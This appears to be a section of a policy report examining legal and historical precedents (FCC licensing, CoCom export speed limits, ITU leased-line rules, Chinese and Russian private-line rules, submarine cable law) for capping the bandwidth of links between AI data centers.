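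The FCC already has a way to identify some of the companies it might exclude. Its order *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (January 2026) requires many license holders, including domestic carriers with section 214 authority, to declare whether a foreign adversary controls them.

### How strong the legal basis is

The FCC bases the exclusion itself on section 214 and on the act's opening section, which names national defense among the agency's purposes. Federal appeals courts have upheld the FCC's earlier security-based revocations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), which supports the proposal, points out that those cases depended on evidence about each company and argues that the FCC can now act against the whole class. That seems right for future entrants, because the FCC gave blanket authority to a class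 by rule and so should be able to narrow the class by rule. An automatic cutoff for companies already in business is riskier, because they would lose their existing authority without individual hearings.

The interconnection ban would rest on section 201(b), which forbids carriers "unjust or unreasonable" practices. The FCC tentatively concludes that connecting with a company that lacks authority because of security concerns is such a practice. Section 251 obliges carriers to connect with "other telecommunications carriers", but the FCC would read that phrase to exclude any company without authority. It compares the ban to its rules on illegal automated calls, which require phone companies to stop accepting calls from any phone company the FCC removes from its robocall database.

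This argument works best for ordinary carriers and telephone traffic. Most data at an exchange point is internet traffic, and the FCC concedes that section 214 does not now cover services based on the internet protocol. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's attempt to treat broadband as a common carrier service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) that the notice doesn't identify which arrangements for exchanging traffic a ban would cover. Section 201(b) governs carriers, so a cloud company could presumably keep its private network linked to a Chinese carrier's data center after every American carrier had disconnected.

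### Objections and what has happened since

The exclusion has drawn little opposition from American companies. In a statement the FCC (2026) published with the notice, chairman Brendan Carr called it the "least controversial" option. VON (2026), which represents internet phone companies, endorsed it but objected to the bans on interconnection and business dealings as too broad.

INCOMPAS (2026) made the most developed case against the interconnection ban, arguing that people and businesses would keep exchanging data with China, so carriers would hand over the same traffic in London, Frankfurt, Singapore or Tokyo. It said Americans would pay more and wait longer for their data, and the FCC would no longer be able to see connections it can now investigate. INCOMPAS asked the agency to limit any ban to direct contracts between carriers, to punish only carriers that knowingly deal with a listed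 company, and to protect those whose traffic reaches a listed company through intermediaries. It did not estimate how much traffic would move, but its basic point is hard to dispute. The ban would remove a Chinese carrier's equipment from American buildings, which has some security value, but it would not reduce what that carrier receives abroad.

Rural carriers worry about losing connections they can't easily replace. NTCA (2026), their trade group, told the FCC that 911 calls depend on reliable interconnection and that rural hospitals need fast links to distant specialists. It warned that a ban covering sites with listed equipment could eliminate important points of presence. TIA (2026), the equipment makers' association, feared that a future administration could use the rules for unrelated goals, so it wanted them to apply only to specifically named companies.

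That fear has some basis, because the Covered List has grown far beyond a few Chinese suppliers. The FCC added all foreign-made routers in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *FCC targets equipment testing and telecom licenses* (2026). If the FCC excluded every company that installs listed equipment, an American carrier might lose its blanket authority for installing a foreign-made router.

*China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese operators are the "primary gateways" for traffic between China and the United States. The subsidiary also said that a ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network. The company has an interest in the outcome, and INCOMPAS's prediction that traffic would take another route suggests a less severe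 effect.

The comment period ended in July 2026, and the FCC doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule since. On November 19 it took a different step against the same carriers, voting to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). That rule doesn't cover the data links between networks. China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and warned of "necessary measures" (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026).

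### Who may connect, and how much they may carry

Even the broadest version of the April proposal would restrict only whom a carrier connects with, not the capacity of the link. A carrier could not run a 1 Gbit/s line to a data center that China Telecom operates, but it could join two Microsoft data centers at 100 Tbit/s. Aguirre's idea of giving each chip a list of permitted partners is similar in this respect.

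Some of the telecom procedures would still be useful for an interconnect cap. Hogan Lovells expects that carriers would have to check who owns the networks they connect with, keep records and watch for changes of ownership. A carrier that already does this could also find out whether the building at the other end of a link is an AI data center. The authority could follow the example of the robocall database by keeping a register of AI data centers and forbidding carriers to connect any large computing site that had failed to register.

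INCOMPAS's objection about rerouting is weaker against a cap on each site's total external capacity. Data sent between two AI data centers has to leave one and enter the other, whichever countries it crosses on the way, so the cap would cover indirect routes as well as direct ones. A cap on direct links alone could be avoided by rerouting, as the interconnection ban could.

### India's permission for private networks

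India, by contrast, requires government permission by default, even for networks that don't serve the public. The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 gave the central government the "exclusive privilege" of establishing and running telegraphs, a term broad enough to include modern data networks, so anyone else needed its permission. The Telecommunications Act of 2023, which the government has brought into force in stages, keeps this rule. Its section 3 requires authorization both to provide telecom services and to "establish, operate, maintain or expand" a telecom network, although the government may grant exemptions in the public interest.

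In India, a captive network is one that an organization runs for itself. In 2022 the Department of Telecommunications created a license for "captive non-public networks", mainly so that factories, ports and similar sites could run private 5G. The holder may use the network for its own operations but may not sell service. In September 2025 the department published draft rules under the new act that include a separate authorization for captive services.

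India's rules are useful for a cap because they require permission to run a network, even one without customers. An Indian regulator can therefore ask what a cloud company has built without first deciding whether the company is a common carrier. The word "expand" in the 2023 act could also give the government a basis for reviewing upgrades, though an authorization for a type of network would not normally require a new application each time the holder buys faster equipment. The captive license was designed around radio spectrum and private use, and it doesn't limit the bit rate of a fiber between two buildings.

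India's approach also burdens many organizations that pose no risk. A US version could apply only to links between AI data centers above a certain size, which would exempt factories and universities.

### What US law would have to add

The closest thing to a domestic cap that the FCC could try today is a new condition on carriers' blanket authority. In its April notice, the FCC asks whether it could condition that authority on a ban on dealings with certain companies. It might use the same method to bar carriers from selling AI data centers more than a set amount of capacity. The FCC would have to show that the limit served public convenience and necessity, perhaps on national defense grounds, and a court would probably scrutinize such a new use of a 1934 law.

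Even if the condition survived, it would cover only common carriers. An AI company could avoid it by negotiating a private lease of dark fiber or laying its own, and the regulator would then have no carrier to ask about the data rate.

The FCC's general jurisdiction extends to all interstate communication by wire, including private networks. But in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the agency can't regulate on that basis alone. Its rules must also be tied to a specific duty that Congress has given it, and Congress has given it none concerning private fiber between data centers.

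Section 706 of the Communications Act does apply to private lines. It allows the President, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, to close or take control of any wire communication facility in the United States. The government must compensate the owners, and the power must end within six months after the emergency ends. The President could use it to shut a link in a crisis, but it would be a poor basis for a speed limit meant to last for years.

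A lasting cap would therefore need a new statute. Repealing the exemption for the continental United States in the Cable Landing License Act would not be enough, because that act covers only submarine cables. The new law would have to bind whoever controls the equipment at either end of a link, whether or not that company is a carrier. It would need to cover links within one state and links shorter than ten miles, and to count separate channels that an operator joins together. Above all, it would have to treat faster equipment as a change that needs permission, which section 214 expressly does not.

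The law could still permit ordinary use automatically. It could follow the model of the FCC's blanket license for submarine terminal equipment, but require registration so that the regulator knows who holds a license. Microsoft could then register its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites and run the link between them up to the legal limit without waiting for approval, but it would have to apply before attaching equipment that could carry more.

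## Limits on how fast a line may run and what it may be used for

US law lets the owner of a private fiber line choose both its speed and its use. In other settings, governments and phone companies have limited speed or use. During the Cold War, Western governments refused to sell transmission equipment above a certain bit rate to the Soviet bloc. Telephone monopolies used to restrict whose messages a company could send over an international line it leased from them. China restricts what a company may connect with a private line that crosses the Chinese border, and Russia requires the owners of such lines to declare what the lines are for.

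### A speed limit on exports

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was a group of Western governments that agreed on what their companies could sell to communist countries. In 1990 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They decided unanimously, and each member enforced the decisions through its own export laws.

CoCom restricted communications lines long before fiber. In March 1959 its members discussed a Belgian plan to sell cable to the Soviet Union. According to CoCom's *Record of Discussion on Proposed Belgian Export of Cables to the U.S.S.R* (1959), the embargo on cables aimed to stop the Soviet bloc from completing an efficient air command system. The arguments for the sale were that cable for modernizing railways wouldn't help complete such a system, and that an East German factory already made the same kind. Exporters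 were still using both arguments 30 years later, when they wanted to sell fiber.

By 1990 the controls included a speed threshold. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1990), a fact sheet from the audit agency of the US Congress, American companies needed no license to sell the Soviet Union some fiber-optic cable, or multiplexers and microwave radios that ran at less than 45 Mbit/s (million bits per second). A multiplexer combines many calls or data streams into one. But most of the telecom equipment the companies were making by then was in the strictest category, and they could sell it only with the consent of every CoCom member.

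A 45 Mbit/s line carries about 670 phone calls. The threshold probably came from a standard North American transmission rate, 44.736 Mbit/s, so it allowed one class of equipment and blocked the next faster one. A licensing officer could check a machine's rate from its specifications without visiting the buyer. The 25 Gbit/s figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more than 500 times as fast, but it would be just as convenient because it matches a standard speed for network ports.

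Even in 1990, 45 Mbit/s was slow for a long-distance line. The first transatlantic fiber cable, TAT-8, opened in 1988 and carried 280 Mbit/s on each fiber pair.

### The Trans-Soviet line

In December 1989 the American phone company US West announced a plan for the world's longest fiber-optic line. It would run 12,000 miles (19,300 kilometers), crossing the Soviet Union and connecting by undersea cable to Japan, Denmark and Italy. The Los Angeles Times' *Trans-Soviet Fiber-Optic Venture to Include US West* put the cost at $500 million and the construction time at three to five years. The partners were the Soviet telecom ministry and phone companies from Japan, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Australia and Denmark.

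The phone companies wanted a new route for the growing traffic between Europe and East Asia, and the Soviet ministry would get modern links between its own cities. West Germany's telecom minister, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, argued for the project in Washington. Supporters also pointed out that fax machines and good phone lines made state propaganda less effective, according to the trade news outlet Tech Monitor. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export controls, reports that British manufacturers told a visiting American delegation the line was a necessity.

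The US government objected mainly because it wanted to keep listening to Soviet long-distance calls. These traveled largely by microwave radio, which spreads beyond the receiving antenna, so an outsider can pick it up. Light in a buried fiber doesn't escape in the same way. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a policy report from around the start of 1991 that strongly opposed the controls, attributes the objection to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. It also cites Amory Houghton, a congressman who had run the fiber maker Corning, as saying fiber could be tapped, but at greater cost.

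James Lemunyon of the US Commerce Department later made the argument in public. In September 1991 he told a congressional commission that a Soviet fiber network would threaten US security by reducing what the intelligence services could hear (Joaniddis, *U.S. spy masters prevent sale of optic fibre to Soviets' experts*, 1991).

The Commerce Department had expected its decision on the line to show how much technology the Soviet Union could now buy. From the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan until May 1989, the United States had vetoed almost every sale to the Soviet Union that needed CoCom's unanimous consent. It had only just begun to consider such sales case by case.

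According to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher personally made the final decision to refuse the fiber line on June 5, 1990, the day after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ended a visit to the United States. They may have decided a little earlier, because a minute of June 1 already mentions American and British refusals. The minute appears in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (UK/Soviet relations) (Part 17)* (2018), a list of declassified files, along with a letter of June 5 in which Thatcher explained to Keith Joseph, a former minister, why the British companies Cable & Wireless and GEC could not have export licenses.

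A senior French official told the National Academies delegation that France understood the American concern about losing intelligence, but that this was a separate issue because CoCom did not exist to help anyone spy on the Soviet Union. France had a commercial interest, since its company Alcatel sold fiber systems, but the argument was still a good one. The members had agreed to withhold equipment that would strengthen the Soviet military, and the United States was using the same veto to keep Soviet phone calls easy to intercept. An interconnect cap that depended on several governments would run into similar trouble if one of them used it for a purpose the others had not agreed to.

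The bit rate was also a poor measure of how hard a line would be for the Americans to tap. A slow fiber is about as hard to tap as a fast one, so a speed limit could protect eavesdropping only indirectly, by keeping most calls on the radio network. The Trans-Soviet case is therefore a better precedent for restricting a type of line than for capping its speed. Capping the speed of links between AI data centers has a more direct rationale, because the time two sites need to exchange gradients depends on the bit rate.

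### How the threshold rose

On June 6 and 7, 1990, just after the refusal, CoCom's members met in Paris and relaxed the rules for Eastern Europe. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia could buy fiber and microwave transmission equipment that ran at up to 156 Mbit/s if they allowed on-site inspection. That limit is just above 155.52 Mbit/s, the basic rate of SDH, a new international standard for fiber networks. Each exporting country could approve these sales without asking the rest of CoCom. CoCom kept a lower limit for the Soviet Union.

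Only weeks earlier, British officials had doubted that inspection would work. They told the National Academies delegation that Eastern European guarantees not to pass equipment to the Soviet Union were suspect at best. Checks would be useful only if they continued for the whole life of the equipment, and the officials didn't believe anyone would pay for that.

CoCom cut its list of controlled goods roughly in half in 1991, Tech Monitor reported. The White House promised a presumption of approval for genuine civilian buyers, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). The new list took effect in September, but the United States still blocked fiber for the Soviet Union.

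The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and on March 5, 1992, the United States dropped its general opposition to selling fiber systems to the new republics. *Allies Ease Curbs on Fiber Optics to Ex-Soviet States* (1992), a US government news report, says the planned rules would allow "medium-speed" systems between cities. They would also allow high-speed links from the republics to the rest of the world, according to Tech Monitor, but continue to restrict cables near military and nuclear sites. That restriction still blocked the Trans-Soviet line.

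Under this proposal, an international link could run faster than a domestic one. Western governments presumably worried less about lines that ended in the West, where they could access the traffic.

The table shows how the limits changed.

| Date | Buyer | Equipment it could buy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Soviet Union | Multiplexers and microwave radios below 45 Mbit/s | None |
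| June 1990 | Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia | Fiber and microwave equipment up to 156 Mbit/s | On-site inspection |
| March 1992, in principle | Former Soviet republics | Medium-speed fiber and microwave systems between cities | Limits near military and nuclear sites |
| April 1994 | Civilian buyers in China | SDH equipment at any speed | The American exporter judged whether the buyer was civilian |

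China had been given easier terms than the Soviet Union since the 1980s, under an arrangement called the Green Line. By 1992 the United States wanted to end that advantage by treating the former Soviet republics better, according to a background note from the British foreign ministry (FCO 1992). But the limits still forced AT&T to cancel its bids for an 800-kilometer fiber link between Nanjing and Wuhan, as Morris reported in *Crossed wires on telecoms* (1993). AT&T expected export controls to have cost it $113 million in sales by the end of 1993. It complained that ECI Telecom, a company from Israel, which wasn't a CoCom member, had sold China six advanced transmission terminals.

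CoCom ended on March 31, 1994. In a confidential message in the British archive file *Pages 125-127 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), the prime minister agreed with President Bill Clinton that CoCom's complex procedures were no longer necessary for trade with Russia. Within days of CoCom's end, the Commerce Department let American companies sell almost all civilian telecom equipment to China without a license, including SDH equipment of any speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that later in 1994 the department formally found that China could get SDH equipment of similar quality elsewhere, so an American ban would achieve little.

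### What the speed limit achieved

The June 1990 refusal kept Western fiber off the main Soviet route for at least 21 months. The delay mattered because Soviet industry could not easily make its own equipment. According to a declassified study in CIA files, the Soviet Union could probably deploy a 5 Mbit/s fiber system, a ninth of the speed it could import without a license. The delay's value to American intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was worthwhile.

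The limits also harmed people in Eastern Europe, who typically waited 8 to 14 years for a telephone. Western companies spent heavily to find ways to comply, and one told a State Department task force that half its research and development went into "working around CoCom". Buyers also turned to suppliers that faced fewer restrictions. Sweden was outside CoCom, for example, so Ericsson could train Hungarian engineers in techniques that US West could not teach. South Korean companies reportedly began talks with the Soviet Union after the United States and Britain refused.

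The limit depended on agreement among a few suppliers, and it weakened as that agreement broke down. Germany threatened to leave CoCom in 1990 unless it loosened its rules on computers and machine tools, and in 1993 Germany indicated that it would block looser rules for computers as long as the United States insisted on tight controls on telecom. A cap on links between AI data centers inside one country would not need foreign suppliers to cooperate if the government could inspect the equipment in use. CoCom had little power of that kind. It could block the sale of a fast multiplexer but could not slow one down after delivery, and buyers could run several slow lines side by side in place of a fast one.

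CoCom also updated its technical limits too slowly. It did not revise its basic specifications for machine tools between 1974 and 1990, by which time manufacturers no longer made tools crude enough to sell freely. Its measure of computer speed didn't suit the fastest computers at all. Intel proposed a moving threshold of 25% of the speed of the fastest computer in commercial service. A 1990 bill would have required the government to adjust its technical limits every year, but President Bush vetoed it over an unrelated section on chemical weapons.

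Such automatic increases would be a mistake for an interconnect cap. CoCom wanted to withhold only advanced equipment, so its threshold had to rise as ordinary equipment got faster. An interconnect cap has to stay below the rate that large-scale training needs. That rate could fall if developers found ways to train with less communication, even while ordinary business traffic grew. The regulator might then have to lower the cap, which would be much harder on companies that had already built their networks around the old limit.

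In April 1994 the United States replaced its test for telecom sales to China, which was based on equipment speed, with one based on the buyer, which proved harder to apply. That fall AT&T shipped advanced network equipment to HuaMei, a joint venture in Guangzhou. A company controlled by an agency of the Chinese military owned half of HuaMei, and several of its directors were officers or had direct military ties. AT&T considered HuaMei a civilian customer because the equipment would link hotels for a commercial demonstration. It did not check with the Commerce Department, and the rules didn't require it to. GAO found that the department had never defined a civilian user or told exporters how to identify one.

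A speed limit, by contrast, would have given AT&T and the department a number to check. That is a good reason to set an interconnect cap in gigabits per second and to rely as little as possible on a company's judgment of what its customer is doing.

### Whose messages a leased line could carry

Phone companies restricted leased lines according to whose messages a customer sent, regardless of the line's speed. The rules came from the CCITT (now ITU-T), the standards committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Under its Recommendation D.1, which covered leased international circuits, a company could use its circuit for its own business but could not resell the capacity or carry traffic for third parties. Recommendation D.6 covered organizations, such as groups of airlines or banks, that ran a shared network for their members.

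The recommendations bound nobody by themselves. Most national phone companies were monopolies, however, and could put the same limits in their contracts.

They did this to protect their income. They charged for ordinary international calls by the minute but usually leased circuits for a flat monthly fee. Suppose a leased line could carry 30 calls at once and cost $50,000 a month. If a reseller filled it for eight hours a day on 20 working days a month, the line would carry 288,000 minutes of calls. At a dollar a minute, the phone companies would have earned $288,000 from the same calls. The reseller could charge half as much and still make a large profit.

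How much the rules restricted a customer depended on the local phone company. In Hong Kong, Cable & Wireless interpreted D.1 and D.6 strictly, so rivals that wanted to sell information or messaging services often could not get international lines at a workable price, while Cable & Wireless and its local affiliate could offer such services.

As governments opened telecom to competition, the limits became harder to defend. In July 1991 the ITU approved a looser version of D.1, *Recommendation D.1 (07/91)*, which is still in force. It left resale largely to national law and to agreement between the phone companies involved. The EEC (1992), the forerunner of the European Union, went further in a directive on leased lines. It accepted some limits on simply reselling capacity to the public, but ruled out others, including limits on messages that neither started nor ended with the customer.

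The United States allowed resale on condition of reciprocity. A tariff clause that Verizon still publishes requires resellers of one of its services to have FCC authorization and show that the foreign country offers equivalent opportunities. President Grant had made a similar bargain over a French telegraph cable.

A phone company could enforce the old rules fairly well on voice traffic. It knew who leased each circuit and where the circuit ended, and a reseller usually had to connect the circuit to the public phone network to reach its customers. The company could look for an unusual number of calls at that connection and cancel the lease if it found one. Data was harder to police because a file from a customer's own office looks much like a file from somebody else's, especially if it is encrypted.

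The phone companies also had a strong reason to look for resold calls, since each one cost them money. Under an interconnect cap, carriers would instead earn more by selling an AI company extra capacity, so a regulator could not rely on them to report violations unless the law penalized them for failing to.

### China's rule on cross-border private lines

China's telecom regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), adopted a limit on use that explicitly mentions data centers. The limit appears in its *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market*, which took effect on January 17, 2017.

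The notice first forbids anyone to set up or lease a private line, including a virtual private network (VPN), to do business across the border without the regulator's approval. A VPN sends encrypted data through another network as if it had a line of its own. The notice then regulates the international private lines that carriers lease to customers. Carriers must keep a central file on the users and tell them that the lines are "only for their internal office use". In English translation, the clause on data centers says that the lines

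> must not be used to connect data centers or business platforms

inside and outside China "to carry out telecom business operations".

The last phrase narrows the ban. A foreign bank may lease a line between its Shanghai office and its London headquarters, but a hosting company may not use such a line to join data centers in Beijing and Singapore and sell service over it. It is less clear whether the ban covers an AI developer that synchronizes training between its own data centers. The developer isn't selling a telecom service, but few people would call a training run "internal office use". China also classifies data center hosting as a telecom business, so a developer that rents computers to others would be more likely to break the rule. The notice sets no maximum speed, so a compliant line may run as fast as the carrier will sell.

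The carriers are well placed to check where a line ends. Only licensed carriers, all of them state-owned, may operate the gateways through which traffic enters and leaves China. They know who leases each line, how fast it is and which buildings it connects. They can see that a line ends in a data center, but not what an encrypted line carries, so the "internal office" test depends largely on what the customer tells them. A customer could also lease a line to its office and run its own fiber from there to a nearby data center. To detect that, somebody would have to inspect the office or notice that it was using far more data than its staff could need.

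MIIT introduced the rule as part of a campaign that lasted until March 2018. The BBC's *China to crack down on censor-busting services* reported that both VPNs and leased lines now needed official permission. *New VPN Regulation Will Not Affect Lawful Users, MIIT Says* (Wu, 2017) reported the ministry's July 2017 statement that the policy would not affect companies and individuals who used VPNs legally.

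Companies were not so sure. The Associated Press reported that month that China Telecom had sent corporate customers a letter saying they could use VPNs only to reach their headquarters abroad. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Foreign firms in China's web box* (2017) reported that some foreign firms feared the controls would weaken their data security and expose trade secrets to Chinese competitors. A diplomat said some had become hesitant to invest more in China.

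Reported cases mostly involve people who sold VPN access to the public. One seller in Guangxi was sentenced to five and a half years in prison in December 2017. CBL's *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, a guide with translations for businesses, warns that managers can be personally liable for unlicensed international line services, and that companies providing hosting, connections or payments can be charged as joint offenders.

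There seems to be little public evidence that MIIT has disconnected a private line for joining two data centers. The rule may have deterred such links, or carriers may have refused to sell them, but nobody has shown how often either happened. The rule is good evidence that a government can write this restriction into carriers' duties, but much weaker evidence that the restriction works.

### Russia's declarations for lines across the border

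Russia's Federal Law No. 90-FZ, often called the sovereign internet law, took effect in November 2019. It requires anyone who owns or controls a communications line across the Russian border to tell Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, what the line is for and what communications equipment is attached to it.

Russian law requires private companies as well as carriers to declare their lines. It therefore reaches the private networks that fall outside section 214 in the United States, and it also covers land lines, which the Cable Landing License Act doesn't. Anyone enforcing an interconnect cap would want the two facts Russia asks for, which the American capacity reports leave out.

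An inspector can compare the declared equipment with the machines at the Russian end and determine the maximum speed from their model numbers. Inspectors cannot check the foreign end this way unless the other country helps. The declared purpose is harder to verify. If an owner declared a line for backups but used it for training, Roskomnadzor could detect this only by studying the pattern of traffic over time or the computers at the two ends.

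The duty also depends on owners declaring their lines. Because each line must cross the border, Roskomnadzor could look for undeclared ones by checking construction records and the carriers on both sides. It doesn't appear to publish the declarations, so outsiders cannot tell how complete or accurate they are. The law sets no speed limit for these lines, and in that respect it is closer to the FCC's reporting rules than to CoCom's thresholds.

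### The objection that these rules serve censorship

China and Russia both use control over international links to restrict what people can read and say. China blocks Twitter and Facebook. Global Voices, which reports on free expression online, cites a 2016 survey that found more than 90 million adults in China had used a VPN to reach restricted social platforms. An unfiltered private line is another way around the blocks. The government limits such lines to office use and keeps a file on each user, so other people cannot use them to avoid the blocks and the government knows who can.

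The Russian law is at least as open to this objection. It also requires internet providers to install equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and can control centrally. In March 2021 the regulator used that equipment to slow Twitter, and researchers measured speeds of about 130 to 150 kilobits per second, too slow for most video. At first the equipment also slowed unrelated websites whose addresses contained "t.co", Twitter's short web address. A state can therefore limit the speed of one kind of traffic on lines it does not own, but it may slow the wrong traffic and can use the same equipment to suppress speech.

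A serious reason to be careful with both precedents is that their enforcement relies on powers that a country with independent courts should not want to copy, such as state control of every international gateway. A register of links or a device for slowing them may also outlast the government that created it for a narrow purpose. The Western record has faults too, since the United States kept fiber from the Soviet Union so that it could keep listening to private calls as well as military ones.

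The objection is weaker against a limit on capacity alone. An inspector can check the endpoints and equipment of a link between two AI data centers without reading the traffic, and the rule would never cover most people's internet connections. Limits on use are more dangerous because someone has to judge what the traffic is for. If a cap exempted backups or users' text, for example, companies would have an incentive to disguise training data as exempt traffic, which would give the regulator a reason to inspect it. A higher cap with no exemptions would let some training traffic through but give the government less reason to inspect anyone's data. If lawmakers did want exemptions, they could base them on where the data goes or how much is sent, and forbid the regulator to read or block it.

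## Links between countries and the authority at each end

A cable between two countries works only while equipment is running at both ends, so either country can keep it out of service, as the United States did with the Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light cable. But each country can inspect only its own end, so a cap on cross-border links depends on what the two governments are willing to tell each other.

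### What the law of the sea leaves to states

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives a state less power over cables the farther they are from its coast. A state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which may extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers). Article 79 leaves the state free to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea (treaty text in CIL, 2011). The article doesn't list the permitted conditions, so they could include a limit on the data rate.

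Beyond the territorial sea, UNCLOS lets every state lay cables on the continental shelf and on the bed of the high seas. The coastal state "may not impede" this on its shelf, except through reasonable measures to explore the shelf and exploit its natural resources. A cable's bit rate has no effect on oil or minerals, so a coastal state could hardly use this exception to limit the bit rate of a cable that crosses its shelf without landing. If it tried, another party to the treaty could take the dispute to the treaty's compulsory procedures.

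Some states claim more power than UNCLOS gives them. China and India, for example, require permits to lay or repair cables in their exclusive economic zones, which extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts its rules on cables as customary law.

A company couldn't easily avoid a cap by putting its data center on a platform at sea. Within 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has jurisdiction over such platforms and the cables that serve them. No coastal state has this jurisdiction on the high seas, but a cable from the platform would still have to land in some country.

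### What the ITU does

No international body licenses cables, but the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes technical standards for them. According to the ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), optical networks that follow these standards have expanded their capacity by about 40% a year over four decades, or about 700,000-fold in total.

The ITU has a stronger role in radio. Governments record their frequency assignments in its international register, and a recorded assignment gains some protection against interference from other countries. A similar register could hold declarations of links between AI data centers, but the ITU's members would first have to agree to create it.

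In 2024 the ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry organization, set up an advisory body on cable resilience. The body approved three sets of nonbinding recommendations in Porto on February 2, 2026, according to the ITU's *International Submarine Cable Resilience Summit 2026* (2026). It held its final meeting on July 10 (ITU, 2026).

The first set, on laying and repairing cables faster, has 11 items. It encourages governments to publish their permit requirements and timelines, name a single point of contact for cable companies, and share data voluntarily. None of the items mentions how much data a cable may carry.

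Officials from China's industry ministry and the British government led the group that wrote this set of recommendations. They could agree on procedures partly because every country gains from quick repairs, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the same governments would accept a limit. But the group recommended lists of contacts who can be reached at any hour, standard notification forms and agreed packages of evidence, and two authorities checking the same link under a limit would need all three.

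### The European Union's map of capacity

In the EU, member states decide who may land a cable, and the EU has no landing license of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, provides funding and advice, including the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/779 on Secure and Resilient Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2024).

The recommendation calls for several things a cap would need. Member states should help the Commission map existing cables and update the map at least once a year. The map should include each cable's "available and potential capacity" and who owns and controls it. The recommendation also encourages member states to make operators report planned changes. Its preamble includes the land route from the beach to a data center in the cable infrastructure, so the map could extend farther inland than the FCC's route filings.

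The Submarine Cable Infrastructures Expert Group's *Security and Resilience of EU Submarine Cable Infrastructures* (2025) reports that the capacity of cables landing in the EU grew from 318 Tbit/s in 2010 to 3,755 Tbit/s in 2024, and that cables under construction would raise it to 8,077 Tbit/s by 2027. These figures are design capacity and don't show how much is lit. According to the annex, the report's map relies on a consultancy's database, outside expertise and cable owners' public announcements. An authority couldn't use such figures to enforce a limit.

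According to the same report, the largest cloud companies own 90% of the capacity between the United States and Europe and lay their new cables for private use. A European authority that wanted to cap a transatlantic link would therefore deal mostly with the same American companies as the FCC does.

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief adopted the *EU Action Plan on Cable Security* (2025) after a series of incidents in the Baltic Sea. The plan covers preventing, detecting, repairing and deterring damage to cables. It leaves their protection mainly to member states and urges those states to apply NIS 2, a binding EU cybersecurity directive, to every operator of submarine communication cables.

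The European Commission approved a "Cable Security Toolbox" on February 5, 2026, containing six strategic measures and four technical ones, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission approves new 'toolbox' to reinforce safety of submarine cables*. The Commission set aside €347 million for cable projects at the same time. The toolbox recommends more routes, more repair ships, less reliance on suppliers from outside the EU and one coordinating authority in each country. It favors funding cable capacity, and none of its measures would limit that capacity.

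### Britain and Australia

Britain has no single license for landing a cable. A company needs a lease to cross the seabed, usually from the Crown Estate, which manages the seabed for the monarch around England, Wales and Northern Ireland, or from a separate body in Scotland. It also needs a marine license for work within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The licensing authority must grant this license for most international telecom cables, but it may attach conditions. Its main concerns are the environment and other users of the sea.

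The UK government reviews security mostly under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Since January 2022, a buyer has had to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of certain communications companies, including some that run submarine cables. Ministers can block the deal or impose conditions. The Act gives them some influence over who owns a cable, but a company that builds its own cable may have no purchase to report, and one that upgrades its equipment has none.

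Australia regulates cable landings more directly. A company that wants to land an international cable needs a carrier license and an installation permit from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). The government can direct ACMA to refuse a permit for security reasons. ACMA has also declared three protection zones, two off Sydney and one off Perth, where it restricts activities such as anchoring and trawling. Damaging a cable inside a zone is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The older Australian law that covers cables outside the zones, as reprinted by CIL, had a maximum of 12 months.

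Australia's cable protection zones encourage companies to land cables in a few places, which would make it easier to find and inspect their equipment. But Australia uses the zones to prevent damage to cables, and its permits don't set a data rate.

| | Who can stop a new cable | What the authority mainly examines | What it does about capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FCC, with the State Department's approval | Owners, equipment and route | Collects yearly figures |
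| European Union | Member states | Varies by country | Recommends a yearly map |
| Britain | Seabed landlord; ministers in some takeovers | Location, environment and ownership | No specific rule |
| Australia | ACMA, if necessary at the government's direction | Route, installation and security | No specific rule |

### Landing rights as a bargain

The US Cable Landing License Act lets the government withhold a license if this would help in "securing rights for the landing or operation of cables in foreign countries". Congress wrote this reciprocity ground while Western Union's cable to Miami was still in dispute. The cable would connect to a British company whose rights had kept American rivals out of Brazil. In 1922, after the Act had passed, the company gave up those rights and the US government licensed the cable.

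Gregory Staple, a lawyer who founded TeleGeography, thinks governments could bargain this way again. In *The coming fight over big tech's subsea cables*, he argues that most countries have granted large American technology companies landing rights for modest fees and limited security conditions. He asks whether the owner of a private cable should have to limit bandwidth for AI services that fail local safety standards. Such a rule would limit use, which raises the usual difficulty of judging what the traffic is for.

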